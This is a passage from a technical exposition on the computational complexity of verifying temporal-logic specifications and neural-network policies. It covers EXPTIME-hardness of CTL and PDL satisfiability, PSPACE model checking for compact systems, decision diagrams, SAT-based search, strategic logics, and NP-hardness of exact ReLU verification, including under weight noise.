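The PDL version differs mainly in how formulas unfold. For example, `⟨α*⟩A` becomes `A ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α*⟩A`. A set that contains `⟨α⟩A` needs a path that follows the program α to a set containing A. A deletion may cut this path, so the algorithm has to search again after every round.

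Writing down all the sets at the start is wasteful. Hustadt and Schmidt point out in *A Comparison of Solvers for Propositional Dynamic Logic* that the structure can be exponentially large even when the answer depends on a small part of it. Emerson and Halpern also describe a variant that starts from the formula and creates only the sets it leads to. Its worst case is no better, but they expected it to run faster in practice.

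Either answer can come with evidence. In *Completeness and Decidability Results for CTL in Constructive Type Theory*, Doczkal and Smolka (2016) used the proof assistant Coq to verify a method that takes any CTL formula and produces either a finite model or a formal proof that the formula has none.

### Why exponential time is necessary

Fischer and Ladner's proof of a lower bound for PDL uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of cells, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and changes its internal state according to a fixed table. The contents of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state together make up a configuration.

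In an alternating machine, the table may allow several moves. An existential configuration accepts if at least one of its next configurations accepts, and a universal configuration accepts only if all of them do. An accepting computation is a tree, much like a winning strategy in a two-player game. Chandra and Stockmeyer, and independently Kozen, showed that alternating machines with a polynomial number of cells solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. They solve no problems outside EXPTIME because a tape of s cells with two symbols has 2ˢ possible contents, so an ordinary computer can list all configurations and work backwards from the accepting ones in exponential time.

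Fischer and Ladner translate such a machine and its input into the PDL formula

`start ∧ [step*] rules`

Its basic facts have the form "cell i contains symbol a", "the head is at cell i" and "the machine is in state q". The formula `start` describes the first configuration. The formula `rules` requires that

- each cell contains exactly one symbol;
- cells away from the head keep their symbols;
- the head moves by one cell at a time;
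- a universal configuration has a step to each of its next configurations;
- an existential configuration has a step to at least one of them.

A model of the formula contains an accepting computation tree, and every accepting tree can serve as a model. A machine that looped without accepting would also satisfy all the rules, so Fischer and Ladner add a counter to the tape to prevent any configuration from recurring.

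The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts. Its size is proportional to the number of cells, even though the tree may contain exponentially many configurations. Every problem in EXPTIME therefore reduces to satisfiability in PDL. Pratt's algorithm decides satisfiability in exponential time, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

The reduction uses only one basic PDL action and its repetition, with no tests, sequences or choices between programs. CTL can express the same things with `AX`, `EX` and `AG`, so CTL satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete too, as Emerson and Halpern noted.

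Limiting the number of basic facts doesn't help either. Rybakov and Shkatov proved in *Complexity and Expressivity of Branching- and Alternating-Time Temporal Logics* (2018) that CTL satisfiability remains EXPTIME-complete even with a single basic fact, and specifications in practice often mention two or three. Restricting the operators is more promising. In *Efficient Temporal Reasoning*, Emerson, Sadler and Srinivasan found temporal logics that have polynomial-time satisfiability and are still useful in applications.

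Satisfiability is harder still for CTL*. It is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 raised to an exponential function of the input length. When n = 10, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, while 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. *CTL+ is Complete for Double Exponential Time*, by Johannsen and Lange, credits the upper bound to Emerson and Jutla and the lower bound to Vardi and Stockmeyer.

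Johannsen and Lange showed that this jump occurs even with a modest extension of CTL that allows combinations such as `E (F s₁ ∧ F s₂)`, the kind of formula that required the robot to pass several shelves on one route. Every such formula has an equivalent in CTL, though sometimes a far longer one. The problem is harder because these formulas can describe a tape more briefly. Fischer and Ladner use separate facts for every cell, whereas Johannsen and Lange number the cells in binary, so k facts can address 2ᵏ cells. To find the same cell in the next configuration, a formula must compare all k digits along one path, which CTL cannot do concisely.

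### A proven gap

The time hierarchy theorem, which separates P from EXPTIME, states roughly that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time.

The proof constructs a problem that can't be solved within the shorter time limit. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program as input. If the text has length n, D runs the other program on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps and then gives the opposite answer. The simulation makes D take somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, but its running time is still exponential. No program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps can give the same answer as D on every input, because its answer differs from D's when the input is its own text.

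A polynomial-time program may exceed 2ⁿ steps on short inputs, but adding enough comments to the program's text raises this limit above its running time. So no polynomial-time program gives the same answers as D, and D's problem lies in EXPTIME but not in P. No polynomial-time test for satisfiability in CTL or PDL exists, because it would also let us solve D's problem in polynomial time.

For CTL and PDL, testing satisfiability would therefore remain harder than checking a listed system even if P equaled NP. Kupferman's *Augmenting Branching Temporal Logics with Existential Quantification over Atomic Propositions* gives the bounds for CTL and CTL* side by side, and the table adds PDL and LTL.

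| Logic | Model checking, system listed | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | linear time in system size × formula length | EXPTIME-complete |
| PDL | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For LTL, checking satisfiability is as hard as model checking, because LTL formulas describe single runs. A formula is satisfiable if one run satisfies it, and a single system can contain every possible run. That system has one state for each combination of truth values of the basic facts, a step from every state to every state, and no restriction on where runs start. A formula φ is satisfiable exactly when this system violates `¬φ`, so a model checker can decide satisfiability. With k facts the system has 2ᵏ states, but the checker can stay within polynomial memory by generating them as needed.

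Translation also works in the opposite direction, because LTL can describe a listed system. For the robot, one clause would be `G (wait → X (wait ∨ cross))`, and the other states get similar clauses. The robot obeys φ exactly when no run satisfies the robot's starting condition, all these clauses and `¬φ` together.

CTL can describe a listed system in the same way, so a satisfiability solver could do model checking, though it would take exponential time. But no single system can be checked in place of all the others. The system with every possible step satisfies `EF crash` and violates `AG ¬crash`, although each formula is satisfiable. Satisfying a formula that mixes `A` and `E` means choosing which branches to keep, and a branch that one part of the formula requires may violate another.

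### Tasks that involve a search

Rybakov and Shkatov give two reasons for testing satisfiability. First, it saves people from trying to build a system that cannot exist, such as one that meets all three warehouse rules. Second, if the specification is satisfiable, the algorithm also constructs a model, which can guide the implementation. For a learned policy, the test is best run before training, since no amount of training will satisfy contradictory rules.

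However, a satisfiable specification may still be impossible to meet in a given environment. For example, the rule `X G full` requires the water tank, which starts at level 1, to be full from the next step onwards. The rule can be satisfied if nobody draws water, but no pump policy can guarantee it, because a user can draw a unit in the first step and keep the tank from filling.

Finding a policy that meets the specification whatever the environment does is called synthesis, and it can be much harder than testing satisfiability. For LTL, Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because the policy must respond correctly to every sequence of inputs. Training avoids this search by producing a candidate without a guarantee, and a model checker then examines only that candidate.

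Even with a fixed policy, checking can be harder if the environment might not offer every choice in the model. In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a drinks machine that repeatedly lets customers choose between tea and coffee. The formula `AG EF tea` is true in the model, meaning that the machine can always serve tea later, but it never will if every customer dislikes tea. Kupferman and Vardi therefore define module checking, which asks whether a formula stays true however the environment restricts its choices, as long as it always leaves at least one.

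The same applies to `AG EF full`, for which the tank passes model checking. If the users draw water at every step, the tank never fills, so the tank fails the module check. `AG ¬overflow` does not have this problem, because removing choices cannot create a new run.

Module checking is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, the same complexity as satisfiability for each logic. To prove the lower bound for CTL, Kupferman and Vardi turn a formula into a small system whose environment can, in effect, build any model. Each main state has a side branch where the environment chooses between a state called "heaven", where a fact q holds, and one called "hell", where it doesn't. q counts as true at that main state only if the environment keeps the step to heaven. The environment can choose differently at each visit, so its choices cover every possible pattern of q. The formula is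 satisfiable exactly when one of these patterns makes it true.

The difficulty depends heavily on whether a system may decide differently at each visit to a state. Kupferman studied the related problem of adding new facts to the states of a listed system so that a CTL formula becomes true. This problem is NP-complete if each state must have the same new facts on every visit, and EXPTIME-complete if they may differ between visits. The first version is in NP because a checker can verify a proposed labelling in linear time.

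For many rules, module checking is no harder than model checking. Kupferman and Vardi show that the two coincide for LTL and for CTL formulas that quantify only over all futures, such as the robot's crash and delivery rules. Rules of the form `EF p` and `AG EF p` need an adapted algorithm that runs in linear time. For any fixed CTL formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the system, so the exponential growth comes from the length of the rule.

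The EXPTIME-completeness of CTL and PDL satisfiability does not imply that checking a given policy is hard. In Fischer and Ladner's reduction, the formula is the entire input, and the difficulty is in determining whether any system satisfies it, since such a system may be exponentially larger than the formula. Someone checking a trained policy already has the system, and the rule is usually short. The check may still be infeasible because the policy has too many states to list, but proving that it is hard requires a separate argument based on how the policy is described.

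## The same kind of policy written as a program: exponentially many states

The six-state robot was easy to check because we had a list of its states. A policy with even a little memory can quickly have too many states to list. Suppose the robot's policy is a program with an n-bit step counter that starts at zero and goes up by one at every step. A bug makes the robot drive into the lane without looking when all n bits are one, so we count that state as unsafe.

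The counter takes two logic gates per bit. Bit `bᵢ` flips exactly when all the lower bits are one, and a carry `cᵢ` keeps track of that:

- `c₀ = 1`
- `cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ ∧ bᵢ`
- `bᵢ′ = bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ`

Here `bᵢ′` is the next value of bit `bᵢ`, and ⊕ outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Each extra bit adds two gates and doubles the number of states. The shortest run to the unsafe state has 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

With 30 bits, that is 1,073,741,823 steps. A computer that simulates a billion steps per second finds the bug in about a second, while a robot that takes one step per second would run for 34 years before reaching it. With 100 bits, the description has only 200 gates, but the shortest unsafe run has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and simulating it at the same speed would take 40 trillion years. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

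A failure after 4 × 10²² years doesn't matter in practice. If the rule covered only the first fifty years, the 100-bit robot would satisfy it and the 30-bit robot would not, which is probably the distinction the owner cares about. But we can't know before checking whether a program's first bad state is ten steps away or 10³⁰.

### Keeping one state in memory

An ordinary search stores every state it has visited to avoid exploring any of them twice. No computer has enough memory to do this for 2¹⁰⁰ states. An algorithm that may guess needs very little memory. It stores the current state, guesses the next one, runs the program to check that the step is possible, and discards the old state. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or has taken 2ⁿ steps, since a shortest run to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. Two states and a step counter take up about 3n bits.

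Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to replace the guessing without using much more memory. To decide whether a run of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from U to V, the algorithm tries every state W as a midpoint and checks each half the same way, allowing at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. For 100-bit states, the recursion is 100 levels deep and stores three states per level, which takes 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, with up to 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ calls, but it proves that reachability for compactly described systems is in PSPACE.

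The problem is also PSPACE-hard. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) translates any Turing machine that uses s tape cells into s small programs that run side by side, one for each cell. Program i stores the symbol in cell i and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. When the head moves from cell 4 to cell 5, programs 4 and 5 take a joint step. Program 4 now stores only the newly written symbol, program 5 adds the new internal state to its own symbol, and the others don't change.

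The combined system steps through the machine's configurations and satisfies `EF accept` exactly when the machine accepts. Its description grows only in proportion to s, so every problem in PSPACE reduces to reachability for such programs. The formula `EF accept` is the same for every machine, so a short formula doesn't make this problem easier, although it does for LTL on a listed system.

### Why CTL does not need more memory

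CTL might seem harder than reachability because its formulas mix "some future" with "all futures", much like alternating machines, which can solve every problem in EXPTIME with polynomial memory. The labelling algorithm needs exponential memory here because it stores labels for every state. According to Kupferman and colleagues, researchers long thought that CTL model checking required storing the whole system.

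They proved that it doesn't, and that model checking for both CTL and CTL* is PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs. To check the delivery rule, `AG (loaded → AF delivered)`, a checker can look for a violation by running one search inside another. The outer search looks for a reachable state where `loaded` is true. From there, the inner search looks for a path that enters a loop without a delivery. Each search keeps only a few states in memory, and when the inner search finishes, the checker can erase everything from it except the answer.

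This works for every CTL formula because the checker switches between "some" and "all" only when it moves to a smaller subformula, so the nesting depth of the searches is at most the formula's length. For a formula of length m and a system with N states, the memory is at most proportional to m × log²(mN). For the delivery rule and 2¹⁰⁰ states, this expression is about 96,000.

The μ-calculus, a logic in which formulas can refer to themselves, doesn't have this restriction. Suppose two players take turns choosing the system's next step. The formula `μy.(accept ∨ EX (accept ∨ AX y))` is true if the first player can force the system into an accepting state. As with the pebble game, a CTL formula needs a separate part for each turn, and a game on a compactly described system may last exponentially many turns. The μ-calculus formula covers games of any length, and Kupferman and colleagues proved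 that checking it on concurrent programs is EXPTIME-complete.

For compact descriptions, model checking is PSPACE-complete for both CTL and LTL, so CTL loses its advantage. Model checking for CTL is then easier than satisfiability only if PSPACE is smaller than EXPTIME, which is assumed but unproven.

### PDL with assignments

PDL model checking is P-complete for listed systems, as Lange notes. One compact version of PDL is the dynamic logic of propositional assignments, or DL-PA. Its only basic actions are `+p`, which makes the variable p true, and `−p`, which makes it false. A two-bit counter is the program

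`inc = (¬b₀? ; +b₀) ∪ (b₀? ; −b₀ ; ((¬b₁? ; +b₁) ∪ (b₁? ; −b₁)))`

and the formula `[inc*] ¬(b₀ ∧ b₁)` means that the bits are never both one. Each further bit adds one more choice inside the innermost brackets, so the program's length grows linearly.

Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues proved in *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) that model checking and satisfiability for DL-PA are both PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm handles `α*` by trying midpoints, as Savitch's does. For a basic action, it only has to test whether the action leads from one assignment of values to another, so the same method works if circuits define the actions.

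Satisfiability is probably easier in DL-PA than in ordinary PDL, where it is EXPTIME-complete. Ordinary PDL doesn't fix what its basic actions do, so a solver has to consider every possible system. In DL-PA, the meaning of `+p` is fixed and only the starting values can vary, so a solver can guess them and then run the model checker.

Some of the same researchers had earlier claimed that both problems were EXPTIME-hard, based on a translation from a two-player game. Then one of them noticed that a similar translation should work for CTL on programs written for NuSMV, a widely used model checker, even though that problem is in PSPACE. They tried it on a game with three variables and got the wrong answer. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* corrects the error. *Resource separation in dynamic logic of propositional assignments* (2021) adds parallel programs to the logic and shows that both problems remain PSPACE-complete.

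### A neural network in a finite simulator

If a neural policy and its simulator both use fixed-width numbers, together they have finitely many states. It is therefore decidable whether the policy ever reaches an unsafe state, whereas with exact real numbers the question is undecidable. The fixed-width problem is PSPACE-complete in the combined size of the weights, the simulator's code and the condition that defines unsafe states.

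The problem is in PSPACE because one step of the closed loop is a Boolean circuit of polynomial size. Adding, multiplying and rounding fixed-width numbers each take a fixed arrangement of gates. A ReLU unit tests the sign bit and outputs zero if the number is negative. Comparing action scores and updating the simulator take more gates of the same kind. If the environment can make choices, the circuit gets extra input bits for them, and the algorithm guesses these bits too. The algorithm can then search for an unsafe run as before, keeping only a few states in memory.

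The pole-balancing policy has a 128-bit state and does 384 multiplications per step. A simple 32-bit multiplier has about 6,000 gates, so the multiplications take about 2.3 million gates, or somewhat fewer if the circuit takes advantage of the weights being constant. A computer can easily evaluate this circuit for one state, but evaluating it for all 2¹²⁸ states is not feasible.

The proof of PSPACE-hardness uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute logical functions exactly. For inputs that are zero or one, the unit `relu(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))` outputs one if all k inputs are one and zero otherwise. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses such a unit to combine the clauses of a logical formula. The unit can also require an input to be zero, if that input is subtracted instead of added and is not counted in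 k.

The configuration of a Turing machine with s tape cells can be written as a string of bits. The next content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours. For each cell, the network has one hidden unit for each possible combination of those three contents, so exactly one of these units outputs one. Each output bit is the sum of the units whose combinations make the machine's table give a one for that bit. This takes a single hidden layer, weights of −1, 0 and 1, and a number of hidden units proportional to s. The simulator only passes the network's output back to the network as its next observation. If accepting configurations count as unsafe, the closed loop is safe exactly when the machine never accepts.

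The n-bit counter is also a small network. Its bit i has the next value

`relu(bᵢ) + relu(L − bᵢ − (i − 1)) − relu(L + bᵢ − i)`

where L is the sum of the i lower bits. The second term switches the bit on and the third switches it off when all the lower bits are one. A network with 300 hidden units can therefore have a shortest unsafe run of 10³⁰ steps. Training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but an algorithm that handles all networks has to handle this one too.

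The PSPACE bound also depends on how the description gives the precision. An instruction like "use 1,000,000-bit numbers" gives it in only seven digits, but every number then takes up a million bits, so the memory required could be exponential in the length of the description. Alsmann and colleagues distinguish this case from a network already on its hardware, where the width corresponds to the size of actual registers. The PSPACE result assumes that width is counted as in the second case.

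### Decision diagrams

Symbolic model checking computes with sets of states instead of handling states one at a time. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) describes it as calculating fixed points. To find all reachable states, for example, the checker starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds all their successors in one operation until the set stops growing.

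Binary decision diagrams can often store such sets compactly. A diagram tests the bits of a state in a fixed order and branches on each value until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". If two branches continue identically, the diagram stores only one copy of the continuation. For example, the set of all 100-bit states with an even number of ones has 2⁹⁹ members, but its diagram needs only 199 test nodes, because after each bit it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

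The order of the tests can greatly affect the diagram's size. A diagram that checks whether two 50-bit numbers are equal needs about 150 nodes if it compares them bit by bit, but over 2⁵⁰ if it reads the whole first number before the second, because each value of the first number must lead to a different node.

For the 100-bit counter, the diagrams stay small, but the search still takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 rounds because each round adds one state. The checker can use fewer rounds by doubling the number of steps each time. It starts with a diagram of all pairs of states at most one step apart, then computes the diagram for at most two steps, then four, then eight. The counter's diagrams stay small, so the checker finds the unsafe state after 100 doublings. But for most systems, the diagrams for such long jumps become too large.

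Hardware often suits decision diagrams because engineers build it from modules with few connections between them. Much of a module's behaviour then depends on a few bits, so many branches of the diagram merge.

Multiplication is much harder for these diagrams. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers is exponentially large for every order of the tests. Multiplying by fixed weights can be easier, but a network adds up many such products. In the pole-balancing policy, every hidden unit depends on all four inputs. Once a diagram has tested two of the inputs, the remaining decision depends on 64 partial sums, which usually differ for different inputs. Few branches can therefore merge, and there may be up to 2⁶⁴ branches.

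### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver looks for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. To find a crash within k steps, the checker writes down k + 1 copies of the state's bits, requires each copy to be a possible successor of the one before, and requires at least one copy to be unsafe. Any solution describes a run that crashes. If no solution exists, the system is safe for k steps, but it may crash at step k + 1. For the 30-bit counter, the checker would need over a billion copies.

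The solver sets one variable at a time and works out which others this determines. When it reaches a contradiction, it looks for a small combination of values that caused it and never tries that combination again. This works well for much of the control logic in hardware, where a single zero input to an AND gate fixes the output.

In a weighted sum of many inputs, fixing a few bits usually doesn't determine the result, so a contradiction tends to involve many variables and rule out few assignments. The formulas also get very large, with over a billion gates for 500 steps of the pole-balancing policy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) notes that existing methods scale worse for networks with finite-precision arithmetic than for networks with idealised real arithmetic, even though only finite-precision networks run on actual computers.

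### What a group of agents could achieve

So far the policy has been fixed. With several agents, one can also ask whether some of them could choose policies that guarantee an outcome. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this as `⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal`, which means the agents in group A have strategies that lead to the goal whatever the others do.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines how hard such questions are when agents see only part of the state and have no memory. A strategy is then a table with one action for every possible observation. An agent that observes 100 bits has a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so even writing down a strategy takes exponential time.

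ATL model checking for compact descriptions is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it gets instant answers to questions in NEXP. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. For SLK, a richer logic that treats strategies as objects and can also express what agents know, the problem is complete for AEXP(poly), the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "for some" and "for all" choices.

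| Logic | System listed | System described compactly |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| PDL | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete (for DL-PA) |
| ATL, agents see everything | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, agents see part of the state | polynomial time with instant NP answers | P^NEXP-complete |
| SLK | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

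The row for partly informed agents covers strategies that only have to work from the actual current state. A stricter version requires a strategy to work from every state that the group's members consider possible. Even deciding what a group can achieve in one step is then P^NEXP-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete under the first version.

He and colleagues also correct a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su that classified the problem for partly informed agents as NEXP-complete. The 2015 paper's hardness proof used a formula about a single step, which is too easy to check to establish NEXP-hardness, and its algorithm switched between the quantifiers "some" and "all" more often than NEXP allows.

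The problem becomes easier once training has produced a policy. A neural network is a strategy with a short description. If every agent has such a policy, checking whether they reach the goal is in PSPACE and doesn't require searching through exponentially large tables. Without fixed policies, all three strategic problems in the table are at least EXPTIME-hard for compact descriptions, so none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm.

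*ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) measures how long strategic checks take in practice. In its benchmark, several agents control a counter, and the checker determines whether a group of them can bring the counter to its maximum before the run ends. A version of the checker that lists states took over 27 hours on a desktop computer to handle nearly 500,000 states. A version that uses decision diagrams handled over three million in less than an hour and a half.

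The 27 hours include solving a game between the group and the other agents, so they don't measure how long it takes to check a fixed policy. But even three million states fit into 22 bits, far fewer than the pole-balancing policy's 128. Long formulas also caused trouble on a model with only about 1,000 states, where the time grew exponentially once the formula listed twelve or more events that had to happen in order. At nineteen events, every tool for turning the formula into an automaton ran out of resources.

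Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers with two automated defenders. The version with decision diagrams checked models with over a million states in less than an hour. It also found the smallest defence budget that guarantees a particular server doesn't remain compromised after ten steps. That budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to judge how suspicious a server looked.

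## One decision of a neural network: the cost of a single step

A step-wise check determines whether any input in a given region can make the network choose a forbidden action. It covers only a single decision, whereas checking a neural policy over whole runs involves a closed loop that may have 2¹²⁸ states or more.

The robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and its network scores the actions forward, left and right. The region is a box, which gives each sensor reading a lower and an upper limit. Forward wins if its leads over left and right, a and b, are both positive, which means min(a, b) > 0. Three more ReLU units can compute this minimum, since min(a, b) = relu(a) − relu(−a) − relu(a − b). The question is then whether a single output, g, can rise above zero in the box. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines exact verification as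 deciding, given a network, a box and a threshold τ, whether g(x) ≤ τ for every x in the box. Here τ = 0.

If the inputs are real numbers, the box contains infinitely many inputs. But each hidden unit is either on, passing on its weighted sum, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network computes one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce this pattern of on and off units are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Maximizing the function under these inequalities is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

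The pole-balancing policy has 64 hidden units and therefore 2⁶⁴ conceivable on/off patterns, but most of them never occur. Each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary in the four-dimensional input space, and 64 such boundaries cut the space into at most 679,121 regions. A computer needs only minutes to solve one small linear program for every region, so it's easy to check every decision of this policy, even though nobody could list its states. Checking becomes difficult with more inputs and more layers.

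### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that finding a violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their argument had a gap. A violating input proves that a violation exists, but NP requires short proofs, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange pointed out that guessing real numbers isn't a workable procedure without a limit on their length.

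The repair is to guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per hidden unit, and then solve the linear program for that pattern. A linear program that has a solution always has one with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange's extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the missing bound directly for every piecewise linear activation function. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that such arguments are a special case of Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem about the logic of addition.

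Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, simple specifications and only a few different weights. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete.

### A logical formula as a network

Hardness proofs of this kind turn a logical formula into a network. Soltanalian's proof is short enough to check by hand. It starts from a formula whose clauses, such as `a ∨ b ∨ ¬c`, each contain three literals (variables or their negations). Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem.

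Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The literal `a` has the value a, and `¬c` has the value 1 − c. Every clause gets four ReLU units:

- three literal units, each computing relu(literal − 1/2), with output weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit, computing relu(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literals, with output weight −1.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, a true literal adds 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to the output and a false one adds nothing. The overflow unit removes the surplus when more than one literal is true:

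| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

So a true clause contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes 0.

The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, and the proof has to show that such values don't help. For example, a = 0.8, b = 0.4 and c = 0.7 give the literals the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the first literal unit is on, and it adds 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. The average L is 0.5, so the overflow unit subtracts about 0.167, leaving a total of about 0.033. Rounding the inputs to 1, 0 and 1 makes the clause true and raises its total to 1/3.

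In general, the four units of a clause compute min(L, 1/3) − D/3, where D is the sum of the three inputs' distances from the nearest whole number. This output is at most 1/3. If rounding the inputs makes the clause false, every literal is at most 1/2 and equals its input's distance, so L = D/3 and the output is at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output.

For a formula with m clauses, the highest output of the network is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. For example, three variables allow eight clauses with different combinations of negations, and every assignment makes exactly one of them false. The network for this formula has 32 hidden units and a maximum output of 7/3, whereas a satisfiable formula with eight clauses would give 8/3. A verifier could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the output can exceed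 2.5. Soltanalian built networks for 18 random formulas, with 72 to 188 hidden units, and an optimisation program found the predicted maximum each time.

To turn this into a policy, we can let g be the score of a forbidden action and give a permitted action a constant score just below m/3. The policy can then take the forbidden action only if the formula is satisfiable.

### Adding noise to the weights

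The weights in this construction fit together precisely, and training is unlikely to produce them. Hard networks may be so rare that a slight random change to their weights makes them easy to check. The simplex method for linear programs has a similar property. It takes exponential time on some contrived inputs, but Spielman and Teng proved that its expected time becomes polynomial when small random noise is added to any input.

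Soltanalian shows that the same hope fails for exact verification, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, as most researchers believe. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. In Soltanalian's setup, an adversary chooses a network, each weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise, and the verifier must give the correct answer for the noisy network. Under the assumption, no verifier can do this in expected polynomial time for every starting network. The result holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1, even with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit.

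The ordinary encoding would fail under this noise, because one unsatisfied clause changes the maximum by only 1/3, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. The proof therefore uses a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied.

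With 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1,800 for the other kind. The threshold is halfway between, at 1,900, which leaves a margin of 100 on each side. Soltanalian bounds how far each weight can move the output, and these bounds imply an average total shift of at most about 52. The noise is therefore very unlikely to push the maximum across the threshold, so a verifier for the noisy network could still be used to tell which kind of formula the network came from. If the noise were twice as large, the bound would be about 104, which exceeds the margin, and the argument would fail.

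The theorem rules out one explanation for why verifiers succeed in practice, namely that a little randomness in the weights always makes verification easy. But it concerns networks that an adversary chooses and random noise then perturbs, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Few inputs, few layers

Many policies for physical systems have only a few inputs, so it matters whether the running time grows quickly only with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies this question. A network with d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units each, and an output layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. Solving a linear program in each region takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the length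 of the network's description. For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with both.

Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm is fundamentally faster than enumeration on all networks, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that solving formulas with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other in a graph with k colours. They translate this problem into verifying a network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A verifier much faster than enumeration could then be used to find such vertices faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

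They also show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can achieve a running time such as 2ᵈ × n³, which would be practical for five inputs and a very wide network. Depth alone also makes checking hard, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if they may have any number of layers. Two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, so 100 such layers produce a function with 2¹⁰⁰ linear pieces.

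For n = 50, six hidden layers and d = 5, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁵⁰ regions. Solving one linear program per region, at a billion per second, would take around 3 × 10³⁴ years. Yet current tools answer many questions about the collision-avoidance networks covered below, which have this shape, in about two seconds.

Both facts can be true because the formula gives only an upper bound on the number of regions in a network of this shape. A particular network may have far fewer inside the relevant box. The lower bound describes how time must grow on the hardest networks as d or ℓ increases, so it doesn't set a minimum time for a single network with five inputs. A verifier that doesn't have to enumerate regions can often rule out a huge number of them with one calculation.

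### Restrictions that make the problem easier

If every unit in a network outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU, the layers combine into a single affine function. Its highest value over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting each input to its upper limit if its combined weight is positive and to its lower limit otherwise. Wurm lists all the previously studied verification problems for such networks as solvable in polynomial time.

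This holds only when the weights are known exactly. If memory faults or imprecise analogue hardware mean that each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other. Wurm proves that checking for a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even without any ReLUs. That problem is NP-hard and lies in PSPACE. Soltanalian's noise is different because it changes the weights once, before the check starts, and the verifier knows the resulting weights.

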